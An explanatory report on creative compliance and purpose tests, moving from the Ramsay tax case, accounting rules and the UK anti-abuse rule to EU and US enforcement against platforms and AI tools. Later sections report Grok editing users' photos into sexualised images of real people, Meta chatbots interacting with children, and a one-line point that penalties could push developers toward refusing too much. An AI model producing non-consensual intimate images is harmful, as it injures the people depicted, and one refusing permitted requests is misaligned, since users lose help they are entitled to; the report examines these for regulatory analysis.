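In the early 1980s the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on a scheme that the Ramsay company had bought to create a tax loss. As McBarnet describes it, the scheme included two loans at 11 per cent interest. The parties used an option in the loans to raise the rate on one to 22 per cent and cut the other to zero, which made the first loan more valuable at the expense of the second. The designers meant the gain to be exempt from tax and a matching loss elsewhere in the scheme to count for tax purposes. Share dealings, liquidations and repayments then returned everyone to roughly where they had started.

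The House of Lords refused the tax benefit because the circular series of transactions, taken as a whole, had produced no real loss. A judge who examined each step separately would have found a real loan, a real sale and a real loss.

Tax planners soon redesigned their schemes around the judges' reasoning, and the tax authority limited its own use of the ruling. It negotiated with the legal and accounting professions over how far it would apply the new approach, and it told inspectors not to invoke Ramsay without central approval because it feared that a weak case would set a damaging precedent.

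By 2004 the House of Lords was treating Ramsay mainly as a way of reading statutes. Judges work out what kind of transaction a provision was meant to cover, then ask whether the actual transaction, viewed realistically, is of that kind. Taxpayers can use this method too. *Tribunal accepts taxpayers' Ramsay argument and allows their appeals* (2025), a case note by the law firm RPC, describes a partnership that received guaranteed licence fees through a circular financing scheme designed to generate tax losses. The taxpayers argued from Ramsay that the fees were neither annual payments nor income, and the tribunal agreed.

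Judging schemes one at a time is also slow. *Timothy Watts v HMRC* (2024), an Upper Tribunal case, concerns losses that a taxpayer claimed for 2003–04 after trading gilt strips, which are separately traded parts of government bonds. A lower tribunal rejected most of his appeal in November 2022, and he appealed again.

### Substance over form, and the true and fair view

Accounting regulators adopted two broad tests in the early 1990s, partly because of devices like the orphan subsidiary. One, substance over form, requires a company to report a transaction's economic effect, whatever its legal label. Suppose a distiller sells whisky to a bank for £10 million and agrees to buy it back a year later for £10.8 million. The deal is labelled a sale, but the distiller has in substance borrowed £10 million at 8 per cent, so its accounts should show a debt.

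The other is the duty to give a "true and fair view". Directors prepare the accounts under the specific rules and then consider whether the result gives a fair picture of the company. If following a rule would prevent a fair picture, they must depart from the rule. A company therefore can't defend misleading accounts just by showing that it followed every rule.

The Financial Reporting Review Panel began enforcing the new regime in 1991. It could ask a court to make directors personally pay for correcting defective accounts, and it said technical arguments about compliance would not deter it from acting against accounts that weren't true and fair. But McBarnet found that by 2001 the panel had never used the override against creative compliance, had used the substance rule once, against a small company, and had taken no case to court.

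The panel did act when companies cited the true and fair view as a reason to depart from a rule. It tended to make them follow the rule, even where there was strong opinion that this produced misleading accounts. McBarnet thought this risked establishing that the rules mattered more than the principle.

McBarnet considered whether the panel had simply frightened companies into behaving. This is possible, but other observers could still point to many aggressive practices. The panel may also have been cautious because its chairman considered its powers "draconian" and it worried about overriding something that Parliament had written into law. One regulator told McBarnet and her co-researcher Christopher Whelan that "a daft judge can kill a standard", and a defeat in court could have encouraged other companies to copy the practice the panel had challenged.

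An untested power can have some deterrent value. David Tweedie, who chaired the body that set the standards, compared it to a cross-eyed javelin thrower, who may not win but will "keep the crowd on the edge of its seats". McBarnet warns that the effect fades if the power is never used, because companies start to see inaction as a sign of doubt about it.

Companies also found ways around the broader wording. Parliament had replaced the old definition of a subsidiary with a test of whether the parent actually exercised control, and deliberately didn't define control any further. Two companies could then each own half of a deadlocked joint venture and claim not to control it, which kept the venture's debts out of both companies' group accounts.

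Some companies treated the true and fair duty similarly, putting the fair picture in the notes and leaving the main figures as the literal rules produced them. They argued that the accounts as a whole complied. But analysts and banks calculate debt ratios from the main figures, and a less expert reader may not understand the notes.

McBarnet's evidence on accounting ends in 2001. Parliament kept the true and fair override in the Companies Act 2006, so directors still have the duty.

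### The UK's general anti-abuse rule

A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that fits the specific rules but was designed to avoid tax. The UK adopted a narrow version, the general anti-abuse rule, in 2013. Older judgments had treated avoidance as legitimate. In 1929 Lord Clyde said that nobody had to help the Revenue put "the largest possible shovel into his stores". HMRC, the UK tax authority, quotes him in its *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) as an example of the approach Parliament has rejected.

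HMRC applies the rule in these steps:

1. **Identify a tax advantage.** This includes a smaller bill, a larger repayment or a later payment date.
2. **Ask whether obtaining it was a main purpose of the arrangement.** HMRC considers what it would be reasonable to conclude from the facts, and doesn't have to prove what anyone intended.
3. **Ask whether the arrangement is abusive.**
4. **Get an independent opinion.** A designated official must approve the case, and three members of an advisory panel then say whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action.
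5. **Cancel the advantage** by a "just and reasonable" adjustment.

The opening steps catch a great deal of ordinary planning, so most of the filtering happens at the question of abuse. Under the *Finance Act 2013*, an arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. HMRC has to show that no reasonable person could defend the arrangement, so a scheme survives if a judge thinks it was unreasonable but accepts that a sensible, well-informed person could disagree.

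The panel and the courts consider whether the result fits the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the aim was to exploit a shortcoming in the law. A large gap between the tax result and economic reality, such as a tax loss far bigger than the money anyone lost, is a warning sign if Parliament probably didn't anticipate it. Following an established practice that HMRC had accepted counts in the taxpayer's favour.

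HMRC gives the example of a hairdresser choosing between trading alone, forming a partnership and setting up a company. These choices have different tax consequences, which the hairdresser can reasonably take into account. HMRC contrasts this with a company that wants to sell its losses to an unconnected, profitable one. Parliament passed specific rules to stop such sales, so a complex series of transactions designed to get round those rules is a much more suitable case for a purpose-based test.

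HMRC bases the final adjustment on what the taxpayer would most likely have done without the abusive scheme, not on what would raise the most tax. If a director would probably have taken the money as a dividend, HMRC taxes it as a dividend, even if a salary would have produced a larger bill.

Australia's rule, Part IVA of its Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, uses a list of objective factors to determine whether someone took part in a scheme for the dominant purpose of obtaining a tax benefit. A dominant purpose is harder to show than "one of the main purposes", but once the authority has shown it, the scheme doesn't get the extra protection of the double reasonableness test.

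### How the UK rule has fared

By June 2022 the panel had published 19 opinions, and Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found that at least 80 per cent concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors. HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices applying the panel's opinions, because one opinion can cover the many people who buy the same marketed scheme. The accounting panel used its powers far less than this.

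The GAAR Advisory Panel judged every scheme unreasonable until April 2022, when it accepted an arrangement in which a director repaid a loan from one company with new loans from others in the same group (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2022). This avoided a tax charge on the old loan. According to Tax Journal's *GAAR panel delivers first opinion in favour of taxpayer*, the panel found no contrived steps and noted that the new loans could still lead to a charge. It also thought the case might have revealed a shortfall in the legislation. A purpose test that catches only clear abuse leaves some gaps for Parliament to close.

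HMRC chooses which cases go to the panel and has good reason to send the clearest ones, so the long run of opinions in HMRC's favour doesn't show that the panel is biased or that the rule works well near the boundary. Tax Adviser complains that so many similar opinions give taxpayers little idea of where the limit is.

Courts have given even less guidance. The rule had existed for almost ten years before HMRC relied on a panel opinion in a tribunal. That case, the First-tier Tribunal's *Wired Orthodontics Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), concerned companies that bought gold for employees to give them money free of income tax. Tax Journal's *GAAR opinions appeals* explains that the tribunal found the scheme failed under ordinary tax law, so it didn't need to consider the anti-abuse rule. The same article suggests that so few people appeal because a taxpayer who challenges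 HMRC and loses faces a penalty of 60 per cent of the tax.

Parliament mainly wanted the rule to deter tax avoidance schemes, but nobody can count the schemes that advisers decided not to sell. The rule clearly hasn't ended avoidance schemes. In January 2026 the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) rejected a plan to avoid inheritance tax by giving company shares to an employee trust, and in July it rejected yet another disguised-pay scheme.

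### Three questions for a compliance programme

American prosecutors face a different problem, because they have to decide how much leniency a company deserves for its compliance programme. The Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, gives them three questions:

- Is the programme well designed?
- Does it have adequate resources and authority to function effectively?
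- Does it work in practice?

The design question includes whether the company identified its own main risks. Prosecutors judge resources and authority by whether compliance staff have enough money, seniority and independence. The last question is the closest to a purpose test. Prosecutors look at how the programme detected misconduct, whether the company found the root cause, and what it changed afterwards.

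Under the 2001 federal sentencing guidelines, which Krawiec quotes, failing to prevent an offence did not in itself prove that a company's compliance programme was ineffective. This is fair, since any large company will have some offenders. But it means prosecutors have to rely more on the programme's visible features, so they may reward cosmetic compliance.

Krawiec reviewed the research available in 2003 and found little evidence that internal compliance structures reduced misconduct, and growing evidence that they did not. She also argued that the law treated companies without such structures so harshly that even honest, well-run companies had to buy more of them, whether or not they worked. American companies were then spending an estimated $200 to $300 million a year on diversity training alone, with mixed results.

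Companies now spend far more on compliance, but serious misconduct continues. *Purpose-Driven Compliance* (Root Martinez, 2026) cites a count in which some parent companies had as many as 225 cases with penalties of at least $1 million each. HSBC agreed to pay $1.256 billion over money laundering in 2012, and a year after that agreement expired, it made another to resolve fraud charges. The drug company Novartis accepted a compliance programme as part of a settlement in 2010 and faced new kickback allegations before the five-year agreement ended.

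These cases show that elaborate programmes can fail, but not that they have no effect. The largest companies have the most employees and the most regulators, so they would have long records of offences even if their programmes prevented many others. A fair test would compare similar companies with stronger and weaker programmes, and adjust for good programmes detecting more offences.

Root Martinez's most useful example is Wells Fargo. Before its fake-account scandal broke, the bank was firing about 1 per cent of its retail workforce each year for sales violations. Senior managers took this as proof that nearly everyone behaved well, but the figure counted only people the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in five (an invented rate), 5 per cent of staff were breaking the rules each year. The managers also treated fraud against customers as a tolerable error rate. An AI developer with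 few recorded policy violations could easily make both mistakes.

She argues that companies have let enforcement priorities define good conduct. In her view, a court's standard for imposing liability is a minimum, and a company should base its own standard on its purpose, the risks of pursuing that purpose, and its ethical commitments. She adds that a business aim doesn't count as a purpose if it can be achieved only through unlawful or unethical conduct, a limit meant to stop managers from choosing a convenient purpose.

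Her evidence that this works is weaker than her criticism of current practice. She credits part of Wells Fargo's recovery to its chief executive, Charles Scharf, who spoke of meeting the bank's own expectations as well as its regulators'. But the bank also replaced more than half of the managers one level below its top committee, so it's hard to say what caused the recovery. She also acknowledges a legal risk in promising more than the law requires. If the law requires a bank to allow one loan modification a year and the bank promises two, it can be liable for refusing the second.

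### The rule-of-law objection

Critics of purpose tests say that people should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. Under a broad test, people may find out only when an official or a judge disapproves of what they have already done, and officials gain considerable discretion. McBarnet reports that British solicitors and accountants made these arguments against the courts' approach after Ramsay. The accounting standard on substance over form took nine years and four drafts, largely because companies and their advisers called it vague and impractical.

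The UK's narrower rule met the same objection. Phillips and Stewart (2013), in *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance*, wrote that the meaning of "abusive" was still unclear for anyone whose affairs didn't match the published examples. Taxpayers bear much of this uncertainty because, under HMRC's *GAAR Part E* (2021), they must cancel any abusive advantage in their own returns, even if HMRC has sent no notice and the panel has given no opinion.

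One remedy is an advance ruling, in which a taxpayer describes a plan and the authority says whether it would object. The anti-abuse rule has no such system, although a clearance under some other tax provisions can protect a taxpayer who disclosed all the relevant facts. Planners can also use rulings as material for new schemes. British tax officials told McBarnet that they disliked informal questions about "hypothetical" transactions, but that these questions showed them the latest schemes. An Australian review in 1999 sought clarity without "mapping the minefield", but McBarnet thought this restated the problem.

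An expert panel limits officials' discretion. HMRC's *Information about the general anti-abuse rule* says the panel consists of independent tax specialists, includes no HMRC staff and reports every view if its members disagree. Tribunals must take its opinion into account but don't have to follow it.

Tax Research UK's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that HMRC would hardly ever proceed if even one panel member thought a scheme reasonable, so members of the profession that designs schemes would have a veto. The published record gives little support to that fear, since as of June 2022 every panel had reached a single view, nearly always against the scheme. But HMRC may have avoided referring cases where it expected a split, and the published opinions wouldn't show that.

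Limiting the test to clear abuse is probably the best reply. HMRC bears the burden of proof, and the double reasonableness test protects anyone with a sensible case. The rule also covers only arrangements made after it took effect, and older ones can be used as evidence only to help the taxpayer. These limits make the rule fairer but also weaker, because a scheme that most experts dislike but a few can reasonably defend falls outside it. HMRC can challenge such a scheme only under other tax provisions.

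### What carries over to content policies

Nobody has applied the UK's procedure to an AI content policy, but several parts of it could be adapted:

| Part of the tax rule | Possible use for a content policy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Judging purpose from the facts | Infer a line's purpose from its effects and the options the company rejected | Most lines serve several purposes |
| Double reasonableness | Ask whether any reasonable safety team could have defended the line | The field has few settled professional norms |
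| Gap between taxable and real income | Compare the violations a company counts with those that outside testers find | Test requests may not resemble real ones |
| Practice that HMRC had accepted | Protect a practice that a regulator knowingly accepted | Regulators have accepted very few so far |
| Independent panel | Get an outside opinion before imposing a penalty | Many experts work for developers or depend on them for access |

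Double reasonableness seems the most useful test. In the invented voice-cloning filter example, sensible people could defend a threshold of 0.80 or 0.60, so a regulator applying the test would leave both alone. At 0.99 the filter stopped hardly any clones, and unless the company had a special reason for that setting, nobody could reasonably call it a safeguard. The regulator could reach this conclusion without proving anyone's state of mind, which Buell would make central to deciding blame.

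The protection for accepted practice would need care, because a developer might defend banning only "clear" intent by pointing out that its competitors all do the same. The British rule gives this kind of argument weight only where HMRC had indicated that it accepted the practice. Without that condition, an industry could make a weak safeguard acceptable just by adopting it widely.

The remedy for tax avoidance carries over badly to AI content policy. HMRC can calculate the avoided tax and collect it, which roughly restores the public finances. A regulator can order a developer to change its filter or take the revenue from an image tool, but neither removes a fake nude from the phones of people who saved it. A purpose test would therefore do more good before a tool launches than afterwards.

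The purpose of a content rule is also harder to identify than the purpose of a tax law. In an opinion on disguised pay, the UK panel said the principles behind the legislation were "all about imposing tax on value passing to a director". Tax law has competing aims too, such as encouraging investment, but Parliament usually writes these into specific reliefs. A content rule often combines aims without ranking them. An age check protects children but exposes adults' identity documents. A model that discusses suicide openly may help one user and endanger another. A company can therefore cite one of these aims to defend almost any line it draws, and a regulator can cite another to attack it.

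Legislators could reduce the problem by stating which aim comes first for a particular kind of output. They could say, for example, that when a user asks to edit a photograph of a real person, that person's consent matters more than the user's creative freedom. Otherwise the regulator has to rank the aims itself while judging a company that has already chosen its own ranking, which makes the rule-of-law objection much stronger than it is in tax.

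## How are regulators and courts judging AI safety policies by their purpose?

No authority applies a general test of whether AI content policies serve their purpose, but European regulators and American courts have begun to ask whether safety measures work, as well as whether they exist. They rely mostly on online platform and consumer protection laws. Many of the European findings are still preliminary, and Meta plans to appeal the largest American rulings.

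### The Temu fine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess the systemic risks of its service, such as illegal content and harm to children, at least once a year. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

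A platform could comply creatively by commissioning a long report about online risks in general. The European Commission rejected something close to this when it fined the shopping site Temu. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes three failings in the company's 2024 risk assessment. Temu relied on information about online shopping as a whole rather than evidence about its own site. It seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products. It also did not properly examine how its design, including its recommendation system and influencer promotions, might spread those products.

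An independent organisation bought products from Temu on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys contained too much of certain chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. The products were selected, so the results don't show what share of all products on Temu was dangerous. But the Commission only had to show that Temu's estimate was much too low, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities also suggested this.

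The Commission judged Temu's risk assessment by whether it could reveal the site's real risks. It didn't have to prove that anyone at Temu wanted to sell unsafe toys or wrote a weak assessment on purpose, because negligence is enough for a fine under the Digital Services Act.

An AI developer's assessment could fail for the same reasons as Temu's, although Temu's case had nothing to do with AI. The developer might cite general research on chatbots and ignore its own logs, claim that harmful answers are rare without testing for them, or blame users for misusing an image editor without asking whether a prominent "edit" button encouraged them.

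The Commission also took 19 months to fine Temu after opening proceedings in October 2024. Temu then had three months to submit a plan for fixing its assessment. Grok's sexualised images spread within days, so a similar case against an AI tool might end long after most of the harm was done.

### Meta's minimum age

Meta's terms say that users of Instagram and Facebook must be at least 13. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) said that Meta had no effective way to check the date of birth a child entered. It took up to seven clicks to reach the form for reporting an underage user. Meta often failed to follow up properly on these reports, and the child could keep using the service.

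The Commission also called Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". The assessment contradicted EU-wide evidence that roughly 10 to 12 per cent of children under 13 use one or both services. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that "terms and conditions should not be mere written statements" and should lead to concrete action, which comes close to banning cosmetic compliance. Meta had the age limit, the sign-up question and the reporting form, but the Commission judged them by how many children under 13 joined and stayed on the services.

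Meta replied that it had measures to find and remove underage accounts and would announce more the following week, according to the Miami Herald's *European Commission warns Meta over failure to keep kids off Instagram, Facebook*. That may be true, and checking ages is difficult. The Commission's findings don't depend on whether Meta acted in bad faith.

The findings were still preliminary in September 2026, when Sarah K (2026) reviewed the year's cases for the Center for Countering Digital Hate in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*. No final decision appears to have followed by early December. She also describes preliminary findings against four pornography sites that asked visitors to declare their own age, and concludes that the Commission now expects more than a procedural exercise. Her organisation campaigns for strict enforcement, so it has reason to see a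 trend, but the Temu decision supports her reading.

A company's old risk assessments can also become evidence against it. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) addressed scam advertisements, including ones with AI-generated impersonations of public figures. Meta had identified scam ads as a risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual assessments for Instagram and Facebook, so Meta can't say it didn't know about the problem. Leaving problems out of an assessment is risky too, since the Commission fined Temu for underestimating its risks. The safest course for a company is therefore to report a problem and then make progress on it.

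### Was Grok part of X?

X is a very large platform under the DSA, so it had to assess its risks well before the image scandal. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that X has produced three annual assessments without mentioning Grok as a potential risk in any of them.

The Temu method doesn't work if the platform leaves its most dangerous product out of the assessment. The DSA covers risks from a platform's service and its "related systems", so the dispute is about what "service" and "related systems" include. Vergnolle identifies three variants of Grok and argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

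X could answer that xAI developed Grok and offers it separately. That argument has some force for Grok's own app and website, but very little for the @Grok account, which edited users' photographs and posted the results publicly on X. X could also note that it added the image-editing button only in December 2025, too late for an earlier annual report. But users had been able to request edits from @Grok since about April, and the DSA also requires an assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks.

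If a platform can decide which products count as part of its service, it can keep a risky chatbot out of its risk assessment, much as British companies kept orphan subsidiaries out of their group accounts. But there is no public evidence of why X left Grok out. X may have read the law narrowly in good faith, or the team that wrote the assessments may have used an old product list.

Vergnolle also criticises what the reports did cover, including one that called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" because X had controls in place. That rating might have been defensible for known images, which a platform can detect by checking uploads against a database. Such a database is much less useful when a tool can create new images.

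Her conclusion about motive is weaker. She writes that Grok's guardrails "were not missing by accident" and that the company removed them or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites allegations in lawsuits, along with press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, but carelessness could also explain a team that small. Her full study had not yet been published when she wrote this.

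The Commission has an open investigation into Grok. It approved X's plan to correct DSA violations in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but Vergnolle still described the Grok investigation as undecided on 3 December. She wants the Commission to use the case to define "related systems", so that platforms can't leave out integrated services as they please. That definition could matter more for future AI products than the size of any fine.

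### The ban on nudification tools

Some AI tools turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The EU banned many of these "nudification" tools from 2 December 2026 by amending its AI Act. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one during the negotiations, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

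Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the final wording. It covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. A company that puts an AI system on the market violates the ban in either of two situations:

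- Making this material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", nobody has to modify the system significantly to get it, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must correct misuse that the company observes or others report. People and organisations using a system face a narrower rule. They violate the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making such material.

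The ban therefore turns on purpose for tools built to undress people, and on safeguards for general tools that can do it. A harmful image doesn't by itself prove a violation, though repeated ones would be good evidence that the safeguards are inadequate. Nobody has tested the wording in court, but it would probably apply to some typical systems like this:

| System | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
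| An app advertised for undressing people in photos | Banned | This is its intended purpose, even if its terms tell users to get consent |
| A general image editor that blocks only certain words | Probably banned | Users can predictably get round the list by rewording their requests |
| A general editor that checks the picture and the context, and rarely fails | Probably allowed | The safeguards are reliable, provided the company fixes the failures it learns about |
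| A general model that a stranger retrains to produce nudes | Probably allowed for the original developer | The stranger had to modify it significantly |

For general tools, a regulator doesn't have to prove why the company's safeguards were weak. A company therefore can't defend an ineffective filter by saying it never intended the images, which removes most of the benefit of a deniable line. The duty to correct reported misuse also makes near-miss tests more useful, because a gap that remains after a tester reports it is evidence of a violation.

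The wording still leaves gaps. Many of the images in the Grok scandal showed women in bikinis or underwear, but the ban refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities. A developer might allow users to put a stranger in a very small bikini and argue that the image shows neither. X's January restriction on "revealing clothing such as bikinis" may be stricter than the law on this point. The word "realistic" also excludes obvious cartoons, which protects satire but lets some humiliating images through.

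The Commission may settle some of these questions in guidelines. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000. The lower cap makes sense for a small developer whose safeguards failed, but it seems lenient for a business whose whole purpose is the banned conduct.

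Enforcement has started slowly. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the law, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had already warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission is also questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how these apps reach users through their platforms. This could work better than pursuing each site, since a banned site can reopen under another name but still needs customers to find it.

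### Deception and nuisance in New Mexico

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's Digital Services Act, so states often use consumer protection law against technology companies. In a deception case, the state compares what a company told the public with the facts, and often with what its staff knew at the time. The state has to show that the company misled people about the standard it applied, but doesn't have to show what that standard should have been.

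New Mexico has won three large awards against Meta in this way or related ways, in two separate lawsuits:

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Who decided | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $375 million | Jury | Misrepresenting how safe Instagram and Facebook were for young people |
| August | $567 million | Judge Bryan Biedscheid | Creating a public nuisance through harm to young users |
| October | $25 billion | Judge Francis Mathew, after a jury verdict in September | Deceiving Facebook users about privacy |

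The March and August awards came from the case in which New Mexico obtained Meta's internal messages about chatbots. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that the $375 million was for misrepresenting the platforms' safety and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm. The jury concluded that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The state sued under a 1970 consumer protection law.

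The August ruling rested on a different legal idea, with Biedscheid comparing Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The comparison emphasizes effects, since a factory that pollutes a river may have to clean it up even if it never told anyone that the water was safe. Biedscheid ordered restrictions on how Meta's AI chatbots can interact with children, a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings and better age checks.

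His order applies only in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline. It also does not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, because rival platforms use them too and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. That is fair to Meta, but it makes a harmful practice harder to restrict once a whole industry has adopted it. The European Commission has been less cautious. In February it made preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, and in July it made preliminary findings against similar features on Instagram and Facebook. TikTok called the findings against it "categorically false".

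The October penalty concerned Facebook users' data, not chatbots or children. New Mexico sued in 2021 after a personality quiz collected data from about 87 million Facebook profiles and the data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2010 that Facebook users controlled how the company shared their information. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that the judge found this promise false and Facebook's deception intentional.

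The penalty is so large because it is calculated per violation. According to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, jurors found 43,899,720 violations, each with a maximum penalty of $5,000, for a total of about $219 billion. The judge reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta had argued for at most $3.4 billion.

The claims closest to a content policy failed. According to Schuettler, jurors rejected the state's argument that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19. (Hendricks describes the verdict more broadly, as also covering misinformation and hate speech.) The jury may have found the evidence for these claims weaker. A promise to remove harmful content is also harder to prove false than a promise that users control their data, because the company can dispute what counts as harmful. Meta's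 lawyers said Meta now removes an estimated 99 per cent of content that violates its standards. That figure depends on Meta's own definition of a violation and on how much violating content it never finds.

Meta said it would appeal the August and October rulings. The state may wait years for the $25 billion, which grows by 15 per cent a year in the meantime. An appeal could also reduce the number of violations. In August, Meta also settled with nearly all the other states and territories for $18 billion and agreed to add child-safety measures. A settlement can change a company's conduct faster than a contested ruling, but it doesn't produce a judgment that later courts can use.

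### What a company must know about a user's age

Sixteen US states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. Many of these laws give minors extra protection, so their effect depends heavily on when a company has to treat a user as a minor.

California's SB 243 applies its special protections for minors only when the company actually knows a user is underage. The federal children's privacy law also requires actual knowledge for general-audience services. Colorado's 2026 act instead requires companies to estimate their users' ages.

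The first approach gives companies a reason to avoid learning which users are minors. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. One company studies how people use its chatbot and correctly identifies 90,000 of the minors. The other never looks, and learns of only the 2,000 whose parents complain. If both laws and courts require actual knowledge, the first company owes extra protection to 90,000 users and the second to 2,000. The second company has lower costs and can truthfully say that it protects every minor it knows about.

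The doctrine of wilful blindness closes only part of this gap, because it probably doesn't apply to a company that never thought of checking. It is also unclear whether a company "knows" what a user has told only the chatbot. If a girl types that she is 14 and no employee reads it, the company has her age on its servers but may argue that nobody there knew it.

OpenAI has described plans to predict the ages of ChatGPT's users, which *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) counts among the company's new safety measures. Under an actual-knowledge rule, which applies only when a developer knows a user is a minor, a developer that predicts ages takes on duties that a competitor avoids by not checking.

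A duty to estimate age removes that advantage, but it reduces users' privacy. JCOTS distinguishes between asking for a birth date, inferring age from a person's behaviour and checking a document such as a driving licence. Inferring age intrudes on privacy because people tell chatbots a great deal. About 14 per cent of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, according to a survey JCOTS cites.

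If the first company's software also misclassifies 5 per cent of its 900,000 adult users as minors, 45,000 adults must either accept a teenager's version of the chatbot or prove their age, perhaps with an identity document. The software has also analysed the behaviour of all one million users and still misses 10,000 minors.

New Mexico's order against Meta shows how a law meant to protect children's privacy could make it harder to find out who is a child. The order requires Meta to use AI to estimate users' ages from signals such as their friends and posts, and to request proof of age from users it knows or estimates to be under 13. But Huamani and Schuettler report that the federal children's privacy law prevents the court from ordering Meta to collect these children's personal data or track them passively, even to check their age.

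Better technology could reduce the loss of privacy from age verification. The European Commission has developed a blueprint for an age verification app meant to preserve users' privacy. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told the Associated Press that age verification can protect privacy, "but it is not easy". Legislators could also choose a standard between the two, under which a company must act on what a reasonable person would conclude from the information it already holds. This would cover a company that already estimates ages for advertising, but a company with no such data wouldn't have to start collecting it.

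### Does this threaten free expression?

An official who judges a content policy by its purpose has to decide what speech the policy should stop. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the New Mexico privacy lawsuit sought "to impose a tax on speech". That describes the privacy claims poorly, since they concerned what Meta told users about their data, but it better describes the misinformation claims that jurors rejected. If a state can collect billions because a company removed too little misinformation, an attorney general with different politics might try to do the same because the company removed too much.

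Penalties could also push developers towards refusing too much, since hardly anyone would sue over an answer they never received.

JCOTS recommends that chatbot laws target design features rather than content, and much of the New Mexico order also targets design. Design rules are less likely to favour one political opinion over another, but they can still restrict lawful speech. A 90-hour monthly limit applies to a teenager reading the news as well as one watching videos for hours, and an age check can discourage adults from asking embarrassing questions.

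Another response is to apply purpose tests first where people disagree least about the purpose. The nudification ban is fairly safe from such disagreement, because it requires a realistic depiction of an identifiable person and depends on that person's consent, not on anybody's opinions. The illegality of child sexual abuse material is also hardly ever in doubt, and Vergnolle worries that if the Commission can't enforce the DSA there, it has little hope with disinformation. But a success against Grok wouldn't show that the Commission could judge disinformation fairly, since that would require deciding which disputed claims are false.

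The DSA also requires platforms to assess the risks their services pose to freedom of expression, so the Commission could in principle fault a company for removing or refusing too much. Its findings against Temu, Meta and TikTok all concern too little protection, so they don't yet show how it would balance protection against freedom of expression.

### Will companies promise less?

If courts punish a company under deception law for breaking its promises, its lawyers may advise it to make fewer of them. New Mexico's awards could easily encourage this. The penalty for misleading people about privacy was more than 26 times the combined $942 million for misrepresenting the platforms' safety and harming young people. The jury's rejection of the content claims also suggests that vague promises are safer than precise ones. An AI developer might therefore replace "our chatbot does not have romantic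 conversations with children", which outsiders could test in an afternoon, with a statement they could argue about for years, such as "we aim to provide age-appropriate experiences".

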